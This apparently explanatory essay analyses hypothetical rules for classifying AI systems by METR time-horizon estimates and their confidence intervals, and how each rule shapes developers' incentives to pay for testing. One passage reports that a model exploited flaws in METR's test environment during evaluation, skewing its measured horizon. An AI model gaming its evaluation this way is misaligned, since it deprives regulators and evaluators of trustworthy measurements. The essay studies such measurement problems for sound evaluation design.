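# How confidence-bound rules for classifying AI systems change how much developers test

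## Time horizons, confidence intervals and three ways to apply a limit

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A regulator that treated systems above a time-horizon limit more strictly would also need a rule for measurement error, because the estimates are commonly uncertain by a factor of two or more. It could compare the limit with the best estimate, or with the upper or lower end of the confidence interval. A developer's reasons to pay for more testing, or to avoid it, depend on which number the regulator uses.

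Some proposals would limit how autonomous an AI system may be, on the grounds that a system that can complete long tasks unsupervised can do more harm before a person notices an error or misuse. A time horizon could be used to set such a limit because it expresses the size of the tasks a system can complete unaided as a single number that a statute could specify.

However, time horizon is only a loose measure of autonomy. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit. On its page tracking them, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that a horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can act alone. When AI systems can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. METR also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to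 operate a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, so a legal limit would have to specify the kind of work as well as the number of hours.

No enacted law appears to treat AI systems more strictly because of their measured time horizon, though this is less certain for pending bills. All the time-horizon limits in the worked examples are therefore hypothetical, including the 8-hour limit applied below.

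### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks without changing the main steps. The Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the hardest, which takes programmers about eight hours. They have to speed up a tool for simulating trades by writing custom code for graphics processors.

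METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that multiplies the times instead of adding them, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

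The AI system then attempts every task, six times each in METR's current practice, inside software that gives it tools and a budget. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The result is a long list of successes and failures, each attached to a human time, and METR fits a logistic curve to the list. If p is the probability of success and t the human time, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

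where α reflects how capable the system is and β how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂ t = α/β. Suppose, with invented numbers and t in minutes, that α is 4.5 and β is 0.6. Then log₂ t is 7.5 and the horizon is about 181 minutes, or three hours. At tasks half as long the same system would succeed about 65% of the time, and at tasks twice as long about 35%. Its 80% horizon, found where the same curve crosses 80%, would be only about 36 minutes.

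A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR examined how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with an estimated horizon at the time of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty in a horizon therefore comes from which tasks happen to be in the set.

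### How uncertain the estimates are

If METR measured the same system again on a fresh set of similar tasks, the estimate would be somewhat different. The standard error, written s, is the typical size of the error from this variation. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95 times in 100 over many repetitions. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above.

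A one-sided bound uses only one end of a confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, the upper end of a 95% interval would be below the true horizon about 2.5% of the time, and the lower end would be above it equally often. A regulator willing to accept a 5% chance of error on one side would set the bound 1.645 standard errors from the estimate instead of 1.96.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of results at random from the existing one, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, then fits the curve again and records the time horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the recorded horizons as the interval. METR resamples families of related tasks, individual tasks and runs.

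Doublings are the natural unit for these errors because the curve is a function of log₂ t, in which one step is one doubling of task length, and because an estimate is more likely to be wrong by a factor than by a fixed number of minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, METR's tasks barely get harder for AI systems as they get longer, so a doubling in that range means little. Outside that range, the relation between doublings and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes doublings a reasonable scale for a limit of several hours.

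In a January 2026 note, a main author on METR's original paper put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. The interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was much wider. Its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

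At the end of that month METR (2026) released the Time Horizon 1.1 set, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more where its predecessor had 14. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so these January figures are not its last word.)

The improvement was short-lived, because the next models solved most of the new tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided even in doublings, with the lower end 1.2 doublings below the estimate and the upper end about 2.5 above it. When a system fails very few tasks, the data contain little evidence of where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR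 told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from the around 14.5 hours he remembered to eight hours or to 20.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about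 a working week, but gives no confidence interval. It adds that the human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates.

Even a correctly computed interval leaves out some sources of error. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the intervals widened by only 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, had a larger effect and raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A 47% increase would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 7 hours 50 minutes.

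Cheating is harder to account for. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those runs. Resampling tasks does not capture the effect of these choices.

### Three rules and one measurement

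Suppose that a regulator sets a limit of 8 hours. A system that it treats as over the limit is "classified", and a system that it treats as under the limit is "cleared". The regulator could adopt any of these rules:

- **Upper-bound rule:** the regulator clears a system only if the upper confidence bound of its horizon is below the limit.
- **Point-estimate rule:** the regulator clears a system if the best estimate of its horizon is below the limit.
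- **Lower-bound rule:** the regulator classifies a system only if the lower confidence bound of its horizon is above the limit.

The table applies them to published 95% intervals, except in the last row, which is invented. The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 table and the fourth from Cotra. Each approximate standard error is the interval's width in doublings divided by 3.92 (twice 1.96).

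| System | Estimate | 95% interval | s, in doublings | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 0.44 | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 0.52 | classified | cleared | cleared |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 0.54 | classified | cleared | cleared |
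| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 0.93 | classified | classified | cleared |
| Invented system | 20 h | 10 h to 40 h | 0.51 | classified | classified | classified |

Under the lower-bound rule, the regulator would have to clear Claude Opus 4.6 even though the best estimate of its time horizon is 50% above the limit, because the data are also compatible with a true horizon of six or seven hours. Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator would classify Claude Opus 4.5 even though its best estimate is well below the limit.

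GPT-5 is a borderline case. The upper end of its interval is 480 minutes, exactly 8 hours, which is not below the limit. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the same model had an estimate of 2 hours 18 minutes and an upper end of 4 hours 41 minutes, so a regulator using the upper-bound rule would have cleared it. The interval was about as wide, in doublings, both times, but the estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks. The result would also depend on the confidence level written into the law. With 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, GPT-5's upper bound would drop to roughly 7 hours and the regulator would clear it. A statute that said only "upper confidence bound" would leave both the tasks and the confidence level unspecified.

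The upper-bound rule is precautionary. It makes a false clearance (clearing a system that is truly over the limit) unlikely, but leads to more false classifications of systems that are truly under it. The lower-bound rule does the reverse, and might appeal to a legislature that wants the state to prove its case before it restricts a product. The point-estimate rule favours neither side, but it ignores how good the evidence is. An estimate of 7 hours 50 minutes leads to clearance whether it rests on ten tasks or on a thousand. The point-estimate rule is also the only one a regulator could apply to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, which comes without an interval.

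Each rule based on a confidence bound has the same effect as moving the 8-hour limit. If the standard error is half a doubling, which is close to the historical norm, then 1.96 standard errors is almost one doubling. Under the upper-bound rule, a system then needs an estimate below about 4 hours to be cleared. Under the lower-bound rule, the regulator cannot classify the system until its estimate reaches nearly 16 hours. A developer can reduce the standard error by having its system measured on more tasks, which moves both working limits towards 8 hours.

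## How measurement noise changes the chance of being cleared

A larger standard error affects a developer's chance of clearance in two ways. Under rules that use a confidence bound, it moves the working limit further from 8 hours. Under every rule, it scatters the estimates more widely around the true horizon, so a system under the limit is more likely to measure over it, and a system over the limit is more likely to measure under it. These effects can work against each other, so working out which developers gain from a noisy test takes a little algebra.

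### From the rules to the formulas

Let d be the margin, the distance in doublings from a system's true horizon up to the limit:

d = log₂(limit / true horizon)

With the hypothetical 8-hour limit, a system with a true horizon of 4 hours has a margin of 1, because one doubling would take it to the limit. A system with a true horizon of 16 hours has a margin of −1. Nobody observes d directly. The regulator sees only an estimated horizon, and the simplest assumption is that its error, in doublings, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero with standard error s:

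log₂(estimate) = log₂(true horizon) + sX

Here X is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The normal distribution function, F(x), is the probability that X falls below x. For example, F(0) is 50%, F(1.645) is 95% and F(−1.645) is 5%.

Under the point-estimate rule, the regulator clears the system if the estimate is below the limit. This happens when sX is less than d, or when X is less than d/s, so the probability of being cleared is F(d/s), where d/s is the margin in standard errors.

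Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator adds z standard errors to the estimate before comparing it with the limit. The number z sets the confidence level, and from here on it is 1.645, which gives a one-sided 95% bound. The system now passes only if sX + zs is less than d, which means that X must be less than d/s − z. Under the lower-bound rule the regulator subtracts z standard errors instead, and the sign of z changes. The chances of clearance are therefore:

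- **Upper-bound rule:** F(d/s − z)
- **Point-estimate rule:** F(d/s)
- **Lower-bound rule:** F(d/s + z)

Engineers who inspect manufactured goods have the same problem. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) calls the working limit an "acceptance limit" and the gap between it and the legal limit a "guard band". In the formulas above, the guard band is zs doublings wide.

Testing companies use the point-estimate rule, which has no guard band. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) makes it the default, calling it "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", and leaves measurement uncertainty out of the test report. But an appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance alone cannot be a valid decision rule. JCGM's definition requires a decision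 rule to describe how it accounts for measurement uncertainty, and simply comparing a result with the limit does not do this.

### Which developers gain from noise

In all three formulas, s appears only in the ratio d/s. If a system is truly under the limit, d is positive, so more noise (a larger s) makes the ratio smaller and lowers the chance of clearance. If the system is truly over the limit, d is negative, so more noise brings the ratio up towards zero and raises the chance of clearance. The constant z doesn't change the direction of either effect, so this holds under all three rules.

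The rules differ in how far noise can move the chance of clearance. As s grows without limit, d/s shrinks to zero whatever the true horizon is, and the chance of clearance approaches F(−z), F(0) or F(z), which are 5%, 50% and 95%, depending on the rule. In that limit, the test provides no information about the system, and the regulator's choice of rule alone determines the chance of clearance.

| Rule | System truly under the limit, as noise grows from zero | System truly over the limit, as noise grows from zero |
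|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | falls from 100% towards 5% | rises from 0% towards 5% |
| Point-estimate | falls from 100% towards 50% | rises from 0% towards 50% |
| Lower-bound | falls from 100% towards 95% | rises from 0% towards 95% |

If a system is truly over the limit, its chance of being cleared under the upper-bound rule is at most 5%, however noisy the test. Under the lower-bound rule, a noisy enough test can raise that chance close to 95%. If a system is truly under the limit, its chance of being cleared is at least 5% under the upper-bound rule and at least 95% under the lower-bound rule. Noise can therefore reduce its chance by up to 95 percentage points under the upper-bound rule, but by no more than 5 under the lower-bound rule.

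### A 4-hour system and a 16-hour system

The next table applies the formulas to the 8-hour limit with two levels of noise. A standard error of 0.51 doublings matches METR's historical norm of a factor of two in each direction. A standard error of 1.02 corresponds to a factor of four and is slightly larger than in METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, where s was about 0.93.

| True horizon | s, in doublings | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
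|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (truly under) | 0.51 | 62% | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| 4 hours (truly under) | 1.02 | 25% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 16 hours (truly over) | 0.51 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 38% |
| 16 hours (truly over) | 1.02 | 0.4% | 16% | 75% |

The first figure comes from dividing the margin of 1 by 0.51, which gives 1.96, and subtracting 1.645. The result is about 0.32, and F(0.32) is about 62%.

Under the upper-bound rule, measurement noise hurts the developer of the 4-hour system. The system's time horizon is half the legal limit, but the regulator would classify it 38% of the time at the historical noise level and 75% of the time at the higher level. Under the lower-bound rule, the 16-hour system, whose time horizon is twice the limit, has those same chances of escaping classification. Under the point-estimate rule, errors are equally likely in both directions, which fits the name "shared risk".

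The chance of being cleared also depends on the confidence level. If the statute used 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645, the 4-hour system's chance under the upper-bound rule would drop from 62% to 50% at the lower noise level and from 25% to 16% at the higher level.

The effect of noise also depends on how far a system's true horizon is below the 8-hour threshold. Halving s again, to about 0.26, would raise the 4-hour system's chance under the upper-bound rule to 99%, though that precision costs money. A system with a true horizon of 7 hours would benefit much less. Its chance is 7% when s is 1.02, 10% when s is 0.51 and 19% when s is 0.26. At exactly 8 hours, the chance is 5% at any level of noise. For a 95% chance of being cleared, a system would need a true horizon of about 2.5 hours when s is 0.51, or about 47 minutes when s is 1.02.

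The same pattern appears in drug approval. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for the chance that a regulator approves a product when the company has to show, at a chosen significance level, that the product works more often than a baseline. The burden of proof is on the company, as it is under the upper-bound rule. For an invented drug that helps 60% of patients, with a baseline of 50% and a significance level of 5%, the formula gives a 64% chance of approval after a trial with 100 patients and 26% after a trial with 25, which has twice the noise. For a drug that helps only 40% of patients, the smaller trial raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.3%. These figures are close to the upper-bound column of the table, although the model is not about AI.

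Each of these percentages is the chance that a system with a given true horizon is cleared. A regulator might care more about the share of cleared systems that are truly over the limit. JCGM calls the first kind of risk "global" consumer's risk and the second "specific" consumer's risk. The specific risk depends on which systems developers submit. Suppose that nine in ten of them have true horizons of 16 hours and the rest have true horizons of 4 hours. When s is 0.51, about 0.2% of the systems cleared under the upper-bound rule are truly over the limit, compared with about 19% under the point-estimate rule. When s is 1.02, the shares are 13% and 64%. The 5% ceiling therefore does not guarantee that at most 5% of cleared systems are over the limit. If the test were pure noise, nine in ten cleared systems would be over the limit, the same share as among all the systems submitted.

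### Two claims that are only partly true

Under an upper-bound rule, more measurement noise can make a system that is over the limit more likely to be cleared. A larger standard error, s, raises the upper bound for any given estimate, but it also makes the estimate vary more. When s is 0.51, the regulator clears the 16-hour system only if its estimate comes out below about 4.5 hours, which is 1.84 doublings, or 3.6 standard errors, too low. When s is 1.02, the estimate has to come out below 2.5 hours. That is 2.68 doublings too low but only 2.6 standard errors, so it is nearly 30 times as likely. Clearance remains rare in both cases, so for systems well over the limit it is a reasonable approximation to say that noise always keeps them from being cleared, even though more noise actually raises their chance.

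Under the point-estimate rule, the regulator disregards uncertainty, but noisier testing still helps only developers whose systems are over the limit. A noisy estimate can miss in either direction, and a miss that changes the result can only hurt a developer whose system is under the limit. For the 4-hour system, doubling the noise raises the risk of a false classification from 2.5% to 16%.

Developers do not know their own margins exactly, which may explain why the claims sound plausible. If a developer thinks its system is equally likely to have a true horizon of 4 hours or 16 hours, its overall chance of clearance is the average of the table's two rows at each noise level. When s rises from 0.51 to 1.02, that average falls from 31% to 13% under the upper-bound rule, rises from 69% to 87% under the lower-bound rule, and stays at 50% under the point-estimate rule. This developer therefore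 loses from noise under an upper-bound rule, as the first claim implies, but under a point-estimate rule it would expect to gain from imprecise testing only if it believed its system was probably over the limit.

### Where the normal model fails

The formulas assume that errors are symmetric in doublings, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided. A symmetric interval of the same width around the 12-hour estimate would run from about 3.4 to 42 hours, but the actual one runs from 5.3 to 66. A regulator using the symmetric interval would clear the system under a lower-bound rule with a hypothetical limit of 5 hours, or under an upper-bound rule with a hypothetical limit of 50 hours. A regulator using the actual interval would classify it under either rule. A statute that let developers calculate a bound from a single standard error would therefore favour them in both cases.

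The shortage of long tasks behind this skew makes it harder for a system to be cleared under the upper-bound rule. Before METR added more long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and afterwards it was 2.3 times. With an 8-hour limit, a system needs an estimate below 1.8 hours to pass if the ratio is 4.4, and below about 3.5 hours if it is 2.3.

Each pair of rows in the table assumes that s is equal for the 4-hour and 16-hour systems, which is unlikely for the same reason. The same set of tasks might give a standard error of 0.51 for a 4-hour system and 1.02 for a 16-hour system, because the stronger system fails few of them. The 16-hour system's chance of being cleared under the lower-bound rule would then be 75%, not 38%. The reported standard error probably also rises with the estimate, since an estimate that is too low by luck falls where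 tasks are plentiful and so has a narrower interval than one that is too high. Both patterns make clearance easier under the rules that use a confidence bound, so the formulas may understate how often a regulator would clear systems that are over the limit.

Another problem arises when the tester has to estimate s itself from a handful of tasks. The usual correction is to replace the normal distribution with the t-distribution, a similar curve with fatter tails, and the UKAS guide shows how to calculate risks with either. With ten independent results, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 1.83 instead of 1.645, and with five it is 2.13. A regulator that kept using 1.645 with five results would clear a system exactly at the limit about 9% of the time, not 5%. These figures are exact only for averages of normally distributed data, so they are a rough guide for a horizon that comes from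 a fitted curve. METR's set may seem large enough to avoid the problem, but few of its tasks are long, and related tasks resemble each other. (Reported intervals can be too narrow for other reasons, which depend on how the developer adds to the test.)

A few tasks can determine the result. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates without the 34 tasks whose contents are public, about 15% of the set. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Under the point-estimate rule, that would move the model from above an 8-hour limit to below it. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

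The normal model also assumes that estimates are right on average, but they may not be, partly because they depend on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Nguyen and Fithian found that their better-fitting curve moved some estimates outside METR's 95% intervals, although those were for weaker systems with horizons of minutes.

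Errors in the human times also affect the chance of clearance. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the most capable systems. A METR author estimated that correcting for this would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Unlike noise, this bias shifts every system's estimates in the same direction. If a 30% correction were right for the 4-hour system, its estimates would centre on 5 hours 43 minutes. With s at 0.51, its chance of clearance would fall from 62% to 24% under the upper-bound rule and from 97.5% to 83% under the point-estimate rule. A bias of the same size would cut the 16-hour system's chance under the lower-bound rule from 38% to 9%.

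The bias could also go the other way. If the only correction needed were the 28% to 47% increase that the LessWrong reanalysis found for people's failed attempts, the 4-hour system would have an 84% to 92% chance of being cleared under the upper-bound rule.

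## How much testing a developer chooses to buy

Testing costs money, so a developer pays for more of it only while the added chance of clearance is worth more than the bill. If n is the number of effectively independent tasks in the test, the standard error is

s = σ/√n

where σ is a constant that describes how noisy the tasks are. Because of the square root, halving s takes four times as many tasks. The examples below set σ to 7.2 doublings, an invented value. It gives a standard error of 0.51 at 200 tasks, which is close to METR's historical error.

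### The developer's calculation

Let B be the stake (what clearance is worth to the developer) and c the cost of each task. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer that buys n tasks can expect to gain

B × F(d/s − z) − cn

Under the point-estimate rule the z disappears, and under the lower-bound rule its sign changes. For a system truly under the limit, the best n satisfies

B × f(d/s − z) × d/(2σ√n) = c

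Here f(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, which peaks at zero and is symmetric. The left side of the equation is the stake multiplied by how much one more task raises the chance of clearance. The developer adds tasks until the value of one more equals its cost.

This example again uses the 4-hour system and the hypothetical 8-hour limit, and assumes that clearance is worth 20,000 times the cost of one task. Under the upper-bound rule, once the developer has bought 200 tasks, one more raises the chance of clearance by about 0.19 percentage points, a gain worth 37 times the task's cost. After about 860 tasks, one more adds only 0.005 percentage points, which is worth about what the task costs, so the developer stops.

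If the system is truly over the limit, extra tasks cost money and lower its chance of clearance, so the developer chooses the smallest test the law allows.

Hossain and colleagues derive the same split in their model of drug approval. The regulator announces a significance level. A company that knows how well its drug works then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol, between a fixed minimum and maximum. It pays a fixed cost plus an amount per patient, and it earns revenue only if the regulator approves the drug. A company whose drug is worse than the baseline always chooses the minimum, because a larger trial is more likely to reveal that the drug is worse. A company with a better drug adds patients until the next one costs more than it is worth. The fixed cost affects whether the company runs a trial, but not the trial's size.

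They also collect rough figures for real drugs. The median revenue they give for a cardiovascular drug is about $3.56 billion. That is 26,000 to 28,000 times the cost of one trial patient, which differs slightly between their text and their table. At that revenue and cost, and with a 5% significance level, their formula implies that a company would enrol about 480 patients if its drug helped 60% of them and the baseline was 50%, and about 6,000 if the drug helped only 52%.

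One of their less obvious results is that when the regulator loosens the standard, a company may run a smaller trial, but a drug that is better than the baseline never becomes less likely to pass. The same holds in the time-horizon example. If the statute used a 90% bound instead of a 95% bound, the developer of the 4-hour system would test on about 730 tasks instead of 860, and its chance of clearance would rise from 99.2% to 99.3%.

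### The best test at different margins

The next table gives the number of tasks that maximises the developer's expected gain, with the resulting chance of clearance in brackets. The stake of 20,000 tasks is invented, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the figure for cardiovascular drugs.

| Margin, in doublings | True horizon | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
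|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 h 44 min | 60 (6%) | 740 (57%) | 45 (95%) |
| 0.25 | 6 h 44 min | 6,100 (86%) | 1,900 (94%) | 200 (98%) |
| 1 | 4 h | 860 (99.2%) | 350 (99.5%) | 80 (99.8%) |
| 2 | 2 h | 270 (99.8%) | 120 (99.9%) | 33 (99.9%) |

Under the upper-bound rule, testing first rises and then falls as the system's margin below the limit grows. It peaks at about 7,600 tasks, for a system with a true horizon of about 7 hours 5 minutes. The 2-hour system is so far below the limit that a modest test is almost certain to clear it. The system at 6 hours 44 minutes needs a far more precise test, and clearance is worth enough to justify the cost. At 7 hours 44 minutes, the developer would need about 56,000 tasks to have an even chance of clearance, which would cost nearly three times what clearance is worth. The developer instead buys about 60 tasks, which raise its chance from 5% to less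 than 6%, so it might reasonably skip testing.

The condition for the best n also puts a ceiling on what a developer would ever spend. Multiplying both sides by n gives

cn = ½ × B × (d/s) × f(d/s − z)

The product (d/s) × f(d/s − z) is at most about 0.76 for any value of d/s, so a developer that knows its own margin never gains by spending more than 38% of its stake on testing under the upper-bound rule. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 12% under the point-estimate rule and 1% under the lower-bound rule. These ceilings don't depend on how noisy the tasks are or what they cost.

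The size of the stake has little effect on testing for a system well below the limit, but much more for one close to it. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer of the 4-hour system would buy about 470 tasks with a stake of 2,000 tasks and about 1,210 with a stake of 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the stake raises testing by a factor of only about 2.6 because the chance of clearance is already close to 100%, so more testing can raise it only slightly.

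The supply of tasks may matter more than either. Even if all 228 tasks in METR's set were independent and equally informative about an 8-hour limit, the 4-hour system would have only about a 67% chance of being cleared under the upper-bound rule. Its developer would want nearly four times as many tasks as METR had, and someone would have to write the rest and work out how long each takes a person. Some of the larger numbers in the table therefore show how much testing the developer would want to do, which may be more than it could do.

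### Which rule gives the stronger incentive

For a system truly under the limit, one more task adds the following amounts to the chance of clearance:

- **Upper-bound rule:** f(d/s − z) × d/(2σ√n)
- **Point-estimate rule:** f(d/s) × d/(2σ√n)
- **Lower-bound rule:** f(d/s + z) × d/(2σ√n)

The second factor is the same in all three, so only the height of the bell curve differs. The curve is higher at whichever point is closer to zero. Since d/s and z are both positive, d/s + z is always the furthest from zero, and the lower-bound rule always gives the weakest incentive. The upper-bound rule gives a stronger incentive than the point-estimate rule only if d/s − z is closer to zero than d/s is. That happens when

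d/s > z/2

With a 95% bound, z/2 is about 0.82, so an extra task is more valuable under the upper-bound rule than under the point-estimate rule only if the system's margin is more than 0.82 standard errors. When s is 0.51, this means a true horizon below about 6 hours.

An extra task is most useful when the result is in doubt. A system far below the limit is almost certain to clear the point-estimate rule after a few tasks, but under the upper-bound rule more tasks can still improve its chances. Very near the limit, the odds of clearing the point-estimate rule are roughly even and more tasks can change them, but the system is almost certain to fail the upper-bound rule.

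As a developer adds tasks, s shrinks, so d/s can rise from below z/2 to above it. The total amount of testing depends on where the developer stops. In the worked example, both rules lead to about 2,340 tasks when the true horizon is 7 hours 21 minutes. The upper-bound rule leads to more testing below that horizon, and the point-estimate rule leads to more above it. At 7 hours 44 minutes, the developer runs 740 tasks under the point-estimate rule and 60 under the upper-bound rule. A legislature that chose the upper-bound rule to get the best evidence about borderline systems would therefore get very little evidence about the systems closest to the line.

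A higher confidence level can make this pattern more abrupt. With a 95% bound, each extra task always adds less than the one before, so there is a single best test size. Hossain and colleagues state in one lemma that this is true of trial patients in general, but the second derivative elsewhere in their appendix allows exceptions. In the time-horizon model, the gain from an extra task shrinks as long as (d/s)² − z(d/s) + 1 is positive. That expression is always positive if z is below 2, but not if z is above 2, as it is for a 99% bound (z = 2.33). Under the 99% bound, the best test in the worked example jumps from about 130 tasks to about 8,700 as the true horizon falls past roughly 7 hours 7 minutes. Over part of the range between those sizes, each task adds more than the last, so a developer partway through that part has good reason to continue.

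A regulator can also design an approval scheme to create this all-or-nothing pattern. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies contracts that give a company a licence to earn profits up to an amount that depends on the strength of its evidence, subject to a cap, rather than a simple approval or rejection. The paper's measure of evidence, the e-value, typically grows exponentially with the number of samples, so each sample adds more to the licence than the last until the company reaches the cap. The company therefore either runs a trial large enough to earn nearly the full amount or runs none, and it has reason to run none if it doubts its product.

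### Building a less capable product

A developer can improve its chance of clearance by testing more or by releasing a weaker system, such as one that is smaller or has restricted access to tools. The choice depends on how far extra tasks move the working limit.

| Tasks | s, in doublings | Working limit, upper-bound rule | Working limit, point-estimate rule | Working limit, lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
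| 200 | 0.51 | 4.5 h | 8 h | 14.3 h |
| 800 | 0.25 | 6.0 h | 8 h | 10.7 h |
| 3,200 | 0.13 | 6.9 h | 8 h | 9.2 h |

Under the upper-bound rule, expanding a test from 200 tasks to 800 raises the working limit from 4.5 hours to 6. A developer can therefore gain permitted capability by measuring more precisely, but the returns diminish quickly. Adding another 2,400 tasks raises the limit by less than one hour.

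A system whose true horizon equals the working limit has only a 50% chance of clearance. The horizon that gives a 95% chance is lower, but adding tasks raises it, from about 2.5 hours with 200 tasks to 4.5 hours with 800 and 6 hours with 3,200.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each doubling of time horizon the developer gives up reduces the stake by the cost of 2,000 tasks, or a tenth of its value at 8 hours. The developer can now choose both the system's horizon and the size of the test. Under the upper-bound rule, its best choice is a system with a horizon of about 4 hours 10 minutes and a test of about 930 tasks. If the price of each task halves, it builds a more capable system, at about 4 hours 44 minutes, and tests it on about 1,510 tasks. In both cases the testing bill comes to half of the value that the developer expects to give up by weakening the product. (This follows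 from the conditions for the best margin and the best n together, and it doesn't depend on how noisy the tasks are.)

The upper-bound rule discourages systems that the statute meant to allow, though a cautious legislature might accept weaker products. The effect is strongest where tests are expensive or long tasks are scarce, and it would be greater for developers with small stakes, since they can afford less precision.

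Under the lower-bound rule, a more precise test has a lower passing limit. A system passes a 200-task test if it measures below 14.3 hours, and a 50-task test if it measures below about 25 hours. A developer that wants to sell a system with a 12-hour horizon would therefore do better to test it on fewer tasks. Under the point-estimate rule, the limit stays at 8 hours whatever the size of the test, although a developer may still leave some margin in case of an unlucky result.

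### If the developer is unsure of its own system

All of this assumes that the developer knows its system's true horizon. In practice it has internal tests and the results of earlier models, which leave it with a range of possibilities. Suppose that its belief about the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. Before the test, its chance of clearance under the upper-bound rule is

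F((m − zs)/√(s² + τ²))

As the test grows, s shrinks to zero and the chance under all three rules approaches F(m/τ), the developer's own probability that its system is truly below the limit.

The table below compares three beliefs, with the same σ and stake as before. In the second row, the developer's best guess for the horizon is 4 hours, but they think it could be off by a factor of two in either direction (m and τ are both 1). This leaves a 16% chance that the system is truly over the limit.

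| What the developer believes | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon is 4 hours | 860 tasks | 350 tasks | 80 tasks |
| It is about 4 hours, within a factor of two or so | 1,180 tasks | 330 tasks | 17 tasks |
| It is equally likely to be 4 or 16 hours | 750 tasks | minimum allowed | minimum allowed |

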